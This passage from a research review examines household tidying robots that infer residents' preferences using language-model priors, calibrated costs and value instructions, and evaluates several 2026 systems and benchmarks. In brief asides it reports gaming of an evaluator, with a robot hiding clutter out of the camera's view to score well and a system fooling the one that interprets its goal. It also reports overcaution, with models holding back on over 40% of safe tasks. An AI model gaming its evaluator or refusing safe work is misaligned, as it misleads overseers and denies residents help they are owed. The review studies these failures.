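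Later tests suggest that language models can infer preferences from behaviour, though not as well as they can follow stated ones. In *PREDICT* (2024), a language model described a user's preferences in words after seeing the user's actions. In a gridworld where the preferences concerned only colours and shapes, this method did 66.2% better than copying the user's actions. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested recent models on a much more varied set of over 290 preferences. The models planned markedly better when they were given the preference than when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. Having a model put the preference into words before planning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

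Armstrong also objected to his own proposal. A language model works with descriptions, and a system could use a phrase such as "human flourishing" fluently without connecting it to the right things in the world. Some readers replied that text reflects the world closely enough for a capable model to learn what its words refer to. Armstrong answered that a system with a goal expressed in words still has an incentive to stretch their meaning. One reader thought a separate system could solve this by interpreting the words, but Armstrong pointed out that the first system could then gain by fooling the second.

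Similarly, if a robot learned to tidy from how a vision-language model rated photographs of a room, it might find that it could get high scores by pushing everything behind the sofa, out of the camera's view.

### From behaviour to rooms

The impossibility result applies to rooms at least as strongly as to behaviour, because a room is partly a product of what people have done in it and contains less information than a full record of their actions. If two explanations of Alice predict the same behaviour, they also predict the same rooms, so no room can help the robot choose between them. Shah and colleagues made the problem solvable by assuming that Alice is noisily rational, which is a normative assumption, although they didn't call it one.

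It can fit real homes poorly, as the pizza box shows. The figure of 0.2 allowed for people who put off taking out the rubbish. For a resident who nearly always did what they wanted, the chance of an unwanted box lying there for days might be only 0.005. The ratio would then be 120, the probability of W would rise to 0.55, and the robot would leave the box where it was, even if it was rubbish.

Armstrong's proposal is probably most useful here. People write a great deal about clutter they have been meaning to clear, so a language model can estimate how often things end up where nobody wants them. One reader replied to his post that writers rarely infer people's goals from their actions, and are often wrong when they do. The reader suggested using a model to predict behaviour from goals and then inverting the prediction. A tidying robot could use the model to estimate how often a tray like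 this would be on the sill if the resident did not want shoes there, then apply Bayes' rule. The model's estimate would be a likelihood instead of a posterior, which makes double counting easier to avoid.

Rooms are still harder to interpret than a game of chess. Kasparov decided where his queen moved, but shoes may be on a windowsill because a guest or child left them there, or because they needed to dry. Text probably explains people's actions more often than it explains where their belongings are. Grounding is also a practical problem, because although "running shoes" is far less open to interpretation than "human flourishing", the robot still has to notice the tray and recognise that someone made it to fit. If the same language model supplies both the prior and the ratio, a mistaken idea of where runners keep their shoes could distort both numbers in the same direction.

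### Systems that come close

A search of research preprints found no system that combines a language model's prior with explicit state-based inference about what residents want, and no comparison of the two on the same task, though it could have missed some work.

The nearest systems apply Bayes' rule to where an object is, rather than to whether it should be left undisturbed. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) first asks a language model a multiple-choice question about the most likely room or surface for an object such as a toaster. The probabilities the model assigns to the answers become the robot's prior, which the robot updates as it looks around. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) also keeps a memory of habits, such as a user always leaving their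 coffee cup on the study table.

A tidying robot could use both methods, but it would get much poorer feedback. A robot looking for a toaster can check its guess by opening the cupboard, whereas looking more closely at the shoes will not settle whether the resident wants them there.

Other systems infer preferences from actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. The program then calculates the posterior probability of each preference. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) looks for two scenes in which a person behaved differently for no stated reason, and has a language model suggest preferences that would explain the difference. Either method might work with rooms if the language model could estimate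 the probability of an arrangement instead of an action.

*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot that spends an observation phase recording where objects are and what the resident is doing, then learns from those records to predict which object the resident will use next. However, this method needs a series of observations, and predicting that someone will reach for a mug at eight o'clock doesn't establish where they want it at noon.

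*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* comes closer to the question of where things belong, but its program uses a language model only when its own model of the user has low confidence. General knowledge therefore has no influence on mistakes made with high confidence, such as learning that a mug belongs in the fridge. With Bayes' rule, a strong prior against mugs in fridges would still make that conclusion less probable.

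A useful first experiment would measure how much the text prior and the evidence from the home each contribute. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different problem, learning how small simulated worlds work. It compares a language model's single unrefined proposal with the full method, which also refines the proposal against data and keeps learning as it acts. The full method raised the win rate from 8% to 83% in one world, but only from 49% to 60% in another where the unrefined proposal was already fairly good.

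Researchers could run a similar comparison in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, using the language model's prior alone, the state alone, and both together. The prior should help with the far-away vase and the batteries, but common sense is right in both cases, so the experiment would also need a room like the one with the running shoes, where the resident wants something that most people don't.

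## Moving, asking or leaving alone: systems of 2026

A robot that is unsure about an object needs an alternative to moving it. Most of the tidying programs described so far choose a place for every object they receive, so they cannot leave an object alone. Some systems published in 2026 add that option, and others let the robot ask a question or learn when someone undoes its work.

### An extra option for things that don't belong

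*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* drops the assumption that every object should be put somewhere. Its program, APOLLO, combines a small model that learns from one person's past arrangements with a language model that it calls only for close decisions. For each object, the small model assigns a probability to every surface in the room and to an extra option, UNPLACED. If APOLLO chooses UNPLACED, it leaves the object out of the arrangement.

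APOLLO abstains when it predicts that this person wouldn't keep the object in this room, which is narrower than leaving an object undisturbed. It doesn't re-evaluate objects already on a surface, so it would leave a misplaced mug in the fridge, just as ContextSortLM would.

APOLLO measures its uncertainty by the gap between its two best options:

margin = p₁ − p₂

The margin is the difference between the highest probability, p₁, and the second highest, p₂. In the researchers' own tests of abstention, APOLLO called the language model whenever the margin was below 0.05. Suppose the small model gives the top shelf 0.41, the desk 0.38 and UNPLACED 0.21. The margin is 0.03, so APOLLO would call the language model to choose. If UNPLACED had 0.50 and the top shelf 0.30, the margin would be 0.20, and APOLLO would leave the object out without calling the language model.

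Uncertainty alone therefore never makes APOLLO abstain. It only changes which model's answer APOLLO uses, and the language model's answer is final. The margin also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If the top shelf has a probability of 0.52 and UNPLACED has 0.44, APOLLO puts the object on the shelf, although there is a 44% chance the person doesn't want it there. With the unequal penalties used earlier for the running shoes, the robot would leave the object alone.

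No existing collection of arrangements included objects to leave out, so the researchers generated one. They had Gemma, a language model with 27 billion parameters, play 30 residents with ten approaches to organising. One approach is to pack surfaces densely with things to look at, another is to keep everything within low reach, and the "exclusionist" approach is to keep very little. Each resident arranged five rooms six times, giving 900 arrangements drawn from 581 kinds of object. For each test, APOLLO received five arrangements of a room and had to complete the sixth.

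Gemma left out more objects than the researchers wanted, so they kept a random 40% of those and removed the rest, which makes the share of objects left out partly their choice. Even the "evidence from the home" in this test came from a language model, and nobody checked whether the arrangements resemble those of real people.

The table shows how often each program was wrong. For objects that belonged in the room, a mistake could mean choosing the wrong surface or leaving the object out. ContextSortLM and APOLLO both used Llama 3.3 70B as their language model. ContextSortLM could also choose UNPLACED.

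| Program | Wrong about objects to leave out (%) | Wrong about objects to place (%) | Wrong overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 78 | 70 | 75 |
| Small model alone | 44 | 83 | 62 |
| APOLLO | 53 | 75 | 61 |

ContextSortLM was the best at choosing surfaces but found a place for nearly four out of five objects that should have stayed out. The small model was better at leaving such objects out but worse at choosing surfaces. APOLLO fell between them on both kinds of mistake, and its overall error rate was only one point below the small model's.

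All these error rates are high, and the overall rate can make a program look better than it is if it leaves out a lot of objects. Averaged over the ten approaches, about 30% of the objects awaiting a decision should have been left out, so a program that left out everything would be right about 30% of them. That looks better than ContextSortLM's 25%, though the comparison is rough because the researchers averaged their scores scene by scene. For the exclusionist residents, 72% of the objects belonged outside the room, so leaving out everything would come close to the 77% that both APOLLO and the small model scored. The researchers don't report how often each program left out something it should have placed, which we would need to know to tell whether it chose well or just left out a lot.

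Calling the language model improved placement but made abstention worse. It was used to decide 57% of the objects, because the small model's top two options were so often nearly tied. With the language model, overall accuracy fell from 53% to 47% for residents who organised by what each room was for, but rose from 24% to 29% for those who kept frequently used things handy. In the most complex third of the rooms, APOLLO left out only 38% of the objects it should have, compared with 51% in the simplest third.

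The test makes little use of a language model's common sense about homes. The researchers deliberately chose unusual preferences and described the furniture in neutral terms, avoiding names like "vegetable drawer" that suggest what belongs inside. In an ordinary kitchen, the same model would probably place things better. It is less clear that it would leave more of them out, since it already had five examples of what each resident excluded.

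APOLLO's design would be safer if it treated two kinds of tie differently. When two shelves are nearly tied, a wrong guess does little harm, and the language model's knowledge of what people keep together may help the robot choose. The robot could leave the object out and ask the resident if putting it on a shelf is nearly tied with leaving it out.

### Calibrated confidence and the cost of a question

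A robot needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether a question is worth asking. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A language model that assigns a 90% probability to people wanting pizza boxes thrown away is calibrated if such judgements are right nine times out of ten. A model can answer most questions about homes correctly and still be badly calibrated, and a robot that relies on the model's confidence will then act too readily or ask too often.

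In *CATWAY*, Erik Derner combines calibration with explicit costs. The system decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It doesn't choose where objects go, but a tidying robot faces a similar choice. CATWAY estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Derner set the costs as follows:

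| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the probabilities are 0.85 for clear, 0.10 for ambiguous, 0.03 for infeasible and 0.02 for unsafe. The expected costs are:

carry out: 0.10 × 5 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.99

ask: 0.85 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.92

refuse: 0.85 × 4 + 0.10 × 3 = 3.70

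The robot should ask, even though the instruction is very probably clear. The 2% chance of danger adds 0.40 to the penalty for carrying it out, almost as much as the 10% chance of ambiguity.

The same calculation works for tidying. In the earlier two-action example, the penalty was 10 for moving an object the resident wanted left and 1 for leaving an object they wanted moved. If asking has a penalty of 0.5 and always gets a correct answer, the robot should move the object when the probability that the resident wants it left is below 5%, leave it when the probability is above 50%, and ask in between. These penalties are also invented, and an interruption at dinner might deserve a larger one than an interruption in the morning.

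CATWAY gets its probabilities by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the answers. Ten identical answers do not justify complete certainty, so Derner adjusts the count:

P(condition) = (n + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

Here n is the number of answers that named the condition, and ν is a correction fitted to labelled examples. ν is larger if unanimous answers were wrong more often in those examples. With these costs, if all ten answers were "clear", a robot that relied on this vote alone would carry out the instruction only if ν was below 5/12, which makes the adjusted probability of "clear" more than about 89%.

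For Gemma 4 31B without a reasoning step, ν was 0.447, just above the limit. A robot using only the vote would therefore have asked about every instruction that all ten answers called clear. This was defensible on the household test, where 38 of the 199 instructions that Gemma unanimously called clear were not. In two new settings, an assembly cell and a delivery robot, all 42 such instructions were clear, so asking about them would have wasted time. Unanimous answers could also be more or less reliable in a new home than in the homes where a robot was calibrated.

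Derner reduced the problem by having the language model also rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is, each from 0 to 1. A statistical model trained on 432 labelled household instructions then converts the votes and ratings into probabilities, so a unanimous vote counts for less if the language model also rates the instruction as ambiguous.

The household test used 441 other instructions and three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each run with and without a reasoning step. The table shows the average cost per instruction, calculated from the costs above.

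| Basis for the decision | Model answers needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses an action directly | 1 | 0.827 |
| Model chooses after reading the costs | 1 | 0.573 |
| Ten-answer vote | 10 | 0.372 |
| One set of stated probabilities and ratings | 2 | 0.325 |
| Vote and ratings (CATWAY) | 11 | 0.277 |

Telling the models the penalties helped, but they still did worse than a rule that used their answers as evidence. CATWAY also carried out none of the 96 unsafe instructions, even after a scripted user insisted on them. The models carried out almost no unsafe instructions when they chose directly, and most of their extra penalties probably came from acting on ambiguous or impossible instructions.

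But CATWAY hesitated more, carrying out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the models chose directly. Some residents might find this tiresome, but they could change the penalties CATWAY uses without retraining anything. If the penalty for asking a question were doubled, the robot would carry out an instruction that was either clear or ambiguous when the probability of "clear" exceeded 71%, rather than 83%.

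The comparison somewhat favours CATWAY, because the direct methods had no labelled examples and needed only one answer. Telling a model the costs worked about as well as CATWAY for four of the six model versions in the new settings and on an outside set of smart-home instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted some of the test instructions, and only one person checked the labels. The test used only text, so no robot had to notice that a scene was ambiguous.

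Derner left ambiguous instructions out of the test when the choice was between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. A robot that asked which of six identical plates to use would detect its uncertainty correctly but fail to identify which uncertainties matter to people. A text prior can help identify those even when it can't resolve them.

### When the resident moves things back

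People also respond to a robot without being asked. If it puts a bowl in the wrong place, they may put the bowl back, leave it, or take it to where they need it next. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova test whether a robot can learn someone's routine and use it to help without instructions, and how well the robot copes with these reactions.

The GAP method receives a log of which objects a person moved, when and where. The language model GPT-4o mini groups these movements into activities and names them, for example as a cereal or oatmeal breakfast. For each activity, GAP maps the usual movements, recording how often one follows another and how long after the activity starts each happens. One program then uses the person's latest movements to estimate which activity is under way, and another predicts what they will do next. If breakfast usually starts at 8:10, the robot can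 put the bowl on the table just beforehand.

GAP evaluates any movement to which it assigns more than 10% confidence. It checks whether the time is right, whether an earlier step is missing, and how often the person has accepted this movement before. If the person puts an object back, GAP avoids repeating the movement for a short time and lowers its estimate of how likely they are to accept it in future.

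The tests used VirtualHome, a household simulator, with three households and several weeks of routines based on crowdsourced data. Another copy of GPT-4o mini simulated the person. When the robot moved an object unexpectedly, this copy received the person's plans for the next two hours and chose to allow, undo or redirect the movement. In the prompt's examples, the person leaves a remote control on the television stand, returns a raw steak to the fridge, and carries a plate from the cupboard straight to the table instead of putting it back first. Patel and Chernova also tested a scripted person who never undoes a movement and fetches each object from wherever the robot has left it.

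SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier programs that learn a person's routine to predict their next movements. The plain language model, again GPT-4o mini, received up to 14 days of the person's movements and predicted what to move next. "Net saved" is the number of movements the robot spared the person minus the number the person made to undo its work, as a percentage of the movements they would have made alone. "Disrupted" is the percentage of their usual movements that they had to start from the wrong place.

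| Method | Net saved, reacting person (%) | Disrupted, reacting person (%) | Net saved, scripted person (%) | Disrupted, scripted person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | -174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| STREAK | -159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of the routine | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

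With the reacting person, the plain language model created far more work than it saved. For every 100 movements the person would have made alone, they made a net 174 extra. With the scripted person, the model saved about as many movements as the earlier programs, though it disrupted twice as many as SLaTe-PRO. The results differ because the scripted person never puts anything back, so the robot loses no points for moving an object unnecessarily until the person needs it.

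Patel and Chernova conclude that a language model's common sense does not by itself produce well-timed, personal help. Their result supports this for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. But the failure wasn't specific to text-based prediction, because STREAK, which learned only from the routine, did almost as badly. It did so even though the researchers limited it to two movements at a time with the reacting person. The plain language model could suggest up to ten and had no learned estimate of what the person would accept. A fairer comparison would give the language model the same checks as GAP.

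The test also shows how misleading a fixed record can be. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 when Patel and Chernova tested them against recorded behaviour, but 0.216 and 0.002 with the reacting person. One bad move changes the room, and the program must then predict from a situation it has never encountered. Most of the tidying tests in earlier sections compared a program's choices with a fixed answer, so they could not detect this failure.

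Even GAP was often wrong. With the reacting person, about 62% of its movements for the current activity and 53% of those for a later one saved the person an action. That success rate might be tolerable for bowls and remote controls, which people can easily move back, but it would be much too low for sorted papers. Patel and Chernova assumed that all of a person's movements took about the same effort, and under that assumption the low 10% cutoff saved the most work.

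The simulated person was prompted to undo a movement only if leaving the object would do harm or they had no foreseeable use for it. A real resident might put a photograph back because they like seeing it there, even though they will never need to pick it up.

Still, a resident's reaction is useful evidence because it can correct a mistaken prior without anyone writing a rule. Patel and Chernova found that STREAK's retraining created a feedback loop because the robot's own movements had changed the rooms it learned from. When they tried to break the loop by leaving rejected robot movements out of the training data, net savings with the scripted person fell by 14.3 percentage points. But learning from reactions works only if the resident can reverse the mistake, which is not possible if the robot breaks a vase.

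### Using a language model's knowledge without its decisions

In both APOLLO's tests and GAP's, the language model had a record of the household's behaviour and still moved too much, so missing information can't fully explain the problem. The prompts may be partly responsible, because a model asked where things should go tends to name places for them. When the *EmbodiSafety* tests offered refusing, asking and taking precautions as answers, leading models were instead too cautious, holding back on over 40% of the safe tasks.

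Derner cites a similar result for software agents, where rewording a request without changing its meaning shifted the rate at which the agent acted by tens of percentage points. If wording matters that much, a model's choice to move an object is weak evidence that moving it is right. A robot can rely on the model's knowledge that people rarely keep mugs in a fridge without also relying on it to decide whether that knowledge is strong enough to justify opening the door.

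The more successful designs separate the language model's common sense from the decision about what to do. GAP uses the language model to identify a bowl, milk and a spoon as a breakfast, and the record of the person's routine to determine which movements to make. CATWAY turns the model's answers into probabilities, then chooses an action according to how bad each outcome would be for the resident. APOLLO separates the two less, because it leaves the entire decision to the language model when the person's own habits are least clear.

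### Written rules on physical robots

APOLLO, CATWAY and GAP have not moved a physical object in these tests. *RobotAgentBench* includes trials with an AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in a real home and in simulated versions of it. In its tidying task, a written household memory removes most of the need to guess what residents want, but the robots still made little progress. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.4 out of 100 for tidying, or 20.7 after ten rounds of improving its own control programs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 6.0. *RobotAgentBench* reports that the models often planned sensible tasks, then got stuck repeating one that the robot couldn't complete. On a matched set of four household scenarios, one of them tidying, GPT-6 Astra averaged 8.7 in simulation and 6.0 in the real home. In a simpler simulated test, a robot only had to touch the object that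 fitted a stated preference or sorting rule. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 38.3% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 60.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 80.0%, though some of the failures may have been failures to reach the object. None of the reported measures counts how many correctly placed objects a robot disturbed, and a robot that keeps failing to pick up one object has little opportunity to disturb others.

Wang and colleagues tested Thea, their system that checks the result after every manipulation, on three kinds of physical robot. In a desk clean-up, the agent loads a short file of tidying rules before it discards a bottle. The file covers what to remove, what to keep and how to report the result, and people can change it by editing the text. This is a sensible precaution, because a bottle on a desk might be rubbish or somebody's drink, and general knowledge about bottles isn't enough to tell which. But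 the rules are only advice, because the language model decides whether a task matches the file's description and how much weight to give its contents. Wang and colleagues put rules that the model must never break into separate checks it can't skip. The main one prevents the robot's base from driving into obstacles, but it would not stop the arm from throwing away the wrong bottle. The check after the action wouldn't catch this mistake either, because it tests whether the action achieved its goal, not whether the bottle should have been thrown away.

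Thea can also ask the user to confirm a borderline action or give permission before it touches something personal. It asks only after consulting its camera and its record of the room, and it can store the answer as a lasting preference to avoid asking again. But the model decides when to ask, so it has to recognize that an object might matter to someone. The stored answer also needs the right scope, so that a resident's permission to throw away an empty water bottle doesn't extend to every bottle on the desk.

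## RobotValues: when a model's defaults differ from what the household wants

Thea can store a resident's answer as a lasting preference, but this only helps if the model then acts on it. Han and colleagues tested whether vision-language models change their choices when told which value to put first. Their benchmark, *RobotValues*, contains 8,707 computer-generated household images. Each comes with a short description of the robot's task and a list of actions it could take next. The lists average about seven actions and contain 59,612 in total. Each action is labeled with the value it serves, such as safety or privacy.

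In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make room for a new shelving unit, sorting boxes and other items into bins for donation or disposal. It comes in with an empty bin and finds a woman absorbed in the mementos in an open box. It could keep loading other boxes, which would serve efficiency, or leave the room until she has finished, which would serve her privacy. The robot's task covers the boxes, but she may be deciding which mementos to keep.

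### What the models chose by default

Han and colleagues sorted the actions under ten norms for household robots:

- safety
- consideration for people's feelings
- privacy
- security of sensitive information
- efficiency
- compliance with social rules
- following the owner's commands
- accommodating what people are doing
- honesty
- loyalty to the owner's interests

RobotValues tested ten open vision-language models used in robotics, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received every scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time, and had to pick the most appropriate action. Each pick counts as a win for that action's value over the values of the other actions. If the options in the storage room served safety, efficiency and privacy, and the model picked the safe one, safety would win once against efficiency and once against privacy.

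The Bradley-Terry method turns these wins into a score w for each value:

P(value i beats value j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety has a score of 3 and privacy a score of 1, safety should win three out of four comparisons between them. If a model picked at random, every value would get about the same score. Although 27.0% of the actions serve safety and only 8.1% serve privacy, a value with more actions has more chances to win but also more chances to lose.

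Safety and accommodation scored high throughout, but privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low for several models. A robot with these defaults might readily clear a blocked walkway, but it might also open a box of letters to sort it, with little regard for privacy.

The low scores don't establish that the models value privacy less than people do, because Han and colleagues don't report which actions people would choose. Some of the privacy actions may also have been poor ideas. The prompt that generated them required an action for each of 17 values, even values that hardly fitted the scene, and the later filters may have missed some weak ones. *Whose Norms?* (2026), by contrast, reports that models hold to privacy norms more strongly than people do in casual situations. Perhaps a model endorses privacy when a question is plainly about privacy, but chooses a safer-looking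 action when one is available.

### Telling the model what to put first

Han and colleagues then named a value and instructed the models to choose an action that served it. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten models.

| Requested value | Correct action (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default | 65.3–79.7 | 34.6–35.7 |
| Different from the default | 13.4–24.6 | 20.1–20.4 |

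When the requested value conflicted with their default, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This doesn't mean they ignored the instruction, because a model that always repeated its default would have scored zero in these cases and 100% when the requested value matched its default. The models fell well short of 100% in the matching cases, so they often changed their choice even when the instruction gave no reason to. Shuffling the order of the options may have caused some of these changes.

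Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. A model may fail to identify which action serves the requested value, or it may identify the action and still choose its default. To distinguish between these, they separately tested whether the models could identify the value a given action served. The models followed conflicting instructions more often when they had answered correctly, so misidentification was part of the problem. But even then they chose the right action only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that the default itself was hard to override.

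This evidence is only suggestive, because labelling one action is easier than comparing seven. In the storage room, asking the woman before touching anything could serve her privacy, her feelings or her routine. A model might correctly label that action "privacy" and still choose a different action that it thinks also protects her privacy.

Accuracy in conflicting cases rose somewhat, to between 15.9% and 31.2%, when the request named a value written for the specific scene, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", even though fewer actions would usually have counted as correct.

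Training helped much more. Training on 70% of the scenes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smallest models, from 18.0% to 77.8% in conflicting cases on scenes it had not trained on. This shows that training can change the model's defaults. However, its accuracy on an outside set of written answers labelled with values rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%, so much of the larger gain probably came from learning how the training dataset labels actions.

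### Larger models and more concrete instructions

Han and colleagues left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and other studies suggest that larger models are easier to redirect. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured justice over autonomy in about 70% of written dilemmas but could reverse this preference when told which value took priority, though less well in Hindi than in the other languages tested. Two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters chose almost at random and often picked whichever option was listed first. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also found that prompts about values shifted some models a lot and others barely at all.

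The clearest counterexample is *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which simulated weeks of home life in which a model controls a robot and residents react to it. In one week, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the family's rules. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example, instead of elders before children. Seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, attempted both versions. They passed 57 of the 77 original attempts, and in 56 of those 57 cases the same model also passed with the rule reversed. One of the two rules went against whichever order the model would have favoured by default.

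Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test is small and covers one family's customs. It also differs from *RobotValues* in the size of the models and in how specific the instructions are. "Serve the children first" specifies an action, while a model told to "prioritise privacy" has to work out which action that requires.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *The Culture Within*, using three open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on published descriptions of customs in 75 countries, and asked the models for advice. The advice fitted the documented custom 60.8% to 75.1% of the time when the prompt included only a relevant value, such as avoiding offence, 76.0% to 82.4% when it included the custom itself, and 92.6% to 95.5% when it included both the custom and the country. The comparison is approximate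 because the prompts with a value covered only a subset of the situations. Still, it suggests that the robots in *RobotValues* would have done better with instructions about what to do.

The models in this study also followed false statements about customs. When a prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its custom, the share of advice that fitted the real custom was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when the prompt named only the country. The models often still had the right answer available. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement inside Llama and Gemma while they were answering, the correct advice returned in most of the cases that the model could answer from the country alone.

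When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, only 5.0% to 7.5% of the advice still fitted the real custom. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, the share was 43.2% to 91.0%.

A household robot could have the same problem with its own memory. If someone leaves a mug in the fridge by accident and a program like ContextSortLM records this as a preference, the planning model may follow that record instead of its own general knowledge.

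### From instructions to evidence in the room

*RobotValues* doesn't test whether a model responds to how a home is arranged. The prompt used to generate its scenes called for situations in which reasonable observers could disagree, and excluded those that were difficult only because of hidden preferences, private memories or earlier agreements. The images rarely need to contain evidence of what a particular household wants, and no right answer depends on it.

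We can therefore only infer what the results imply for such evidence. A direct request is usually stronger evidence of what a resident wants than the position of a box. If a model keeps to its default even after a direct request, a subtler clue is unlikely to change its choice. For example, the woman in the storage room might have sorted some photographs into piles on the floor. The piles are evidence that she hasn't finished, but a model that fails to put her feelings first when told to may well clear them away.

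This inference is strongest for small models that have to interpret an abstract value, and weaker for the systems that turned evidence into a specific rule. In Wu and colleagues' tests of TidyBot, a few example placements were enough to redirect a much older language model, especially once it had summarised them. A robot could likewise turn the piles into the instruction "leave the sorted photographs where they are until she has finished" before planning its next action.

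The robot would still have to notice the piles and interpret them correctly. Because models can follow a stated rule too readily, the instruction should also state how much evidence supports the rule. A rule inferred from one glance at the floor could be labeled a guess. In Arif and colleagues' prompts, the user's doubt similarly made the models less willing to accept a false custom.

Researchers could test the inference by showing a model two pictures of the same storage room, one with the photographs in piles and one with them scattered, and measuring how often its choice changed.

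### Scenes, reactions and labels from models

Language models wrote the scenes and actions in *RobotValues*. For each action, a model also wrote what someone like the woman in the storage room might think of it, and a model given another prompt extracted the value from these reactions. This gives the labels some connection to the people the action would affect, but those people are simulated. In *Housekeep*, ten real people judged each placement.

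An image model, GPT-Image-2, then drew the scenes, and GPT-5.4-mini filtered the results at several stages. One researcher also looked through the roughly 10,000 remaining images and removed 1,366. This took about 30 hours, or 11 seconds per image, which is enough time to catch a distorted hand but probably not to reconsider whether the actions make sense.

Two of the researchers checked about 100 decisions by each filter. The filters agreed well with the researchers on individual criteria, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.98, but less well on whether a scenario should pass overall, with an F1 score of 0.68. The reported checks don't cover the step in which GPT-5.4-mini assigned each specific value to one of the ten norms, and the main results depend on these assignments. If GPT-5.4-mini assigned a considerate action to accommodation, a model told to be considerate would have been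 marked wrong for choosing it.

To make the scenes more varied, Han and colleagues based them on respondents to the World Values Survey from 64 countries. One prompt describes a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who works part-time and lives with a parent-in-law. These facts come from the survey, but a language model made up her home and what she would mind a robot doing there.

### Whose norms the defaults reflect

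Models may underestimate how much such homes differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' predictions with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each predicted the average rating for every society.

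The models predicted differences between societies that were only 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. They also predicted poorly which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their predictions and the survey was 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Prompting in the local language helped a little.

When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own predictions for the United States in three cases and second closest in the fourth. The ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. By default, the models seem to follow their own idea of American norms more than the actual norms.

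Arif and colleagues found a similar default in models' advice. When no country was named, the advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. In one of their examples, a guest brings a wrapped present to a birthday party, and the custom listed for Indonesia is to set it aside and open it later. A robot tidying up afterwards might assume the host had forgotten the unopened present, unless the robot had been told which country it was in.

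Robots' decisions about people show a related skew. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines 57,600 decisions by four older models, including GPT-4o, about whom a robot should help first. It compares them with how strongly people in the United States, Mexico, China and Japan favour, for example, the young over the old. The match was nearly twice as good for decisions in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures improved the match most consistently, while prompts that only asked for reasoning could make it worse. The human preferences came from dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, so they are an imperfect standard for help at home.

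The skew can also affect which objects a robot recognises. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites several studies showing that common datasets of captioned images contain far more images from North America and Europe than from Africa, South Asia and parts of Latin America. A vision-language model trained on them may fail to identify a household object that is ordinary where the robot works, and so be unable to predict where it belongs.

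None of these studies measured where people keep their belongings, but a model that underestimates how much household preferences vary would give a robot too narrow a prior. If the width σ of a text prior in Shah and colleagues' algorithm were half as large as it should be, evidence from the home would have to be four times as strong to balance the prior. The factor of four is only an illustration, because Eriksson and colleagues measured differences between societies, not households. A designer could set σ from a survey of real homes instead of relying on the model's estimate.
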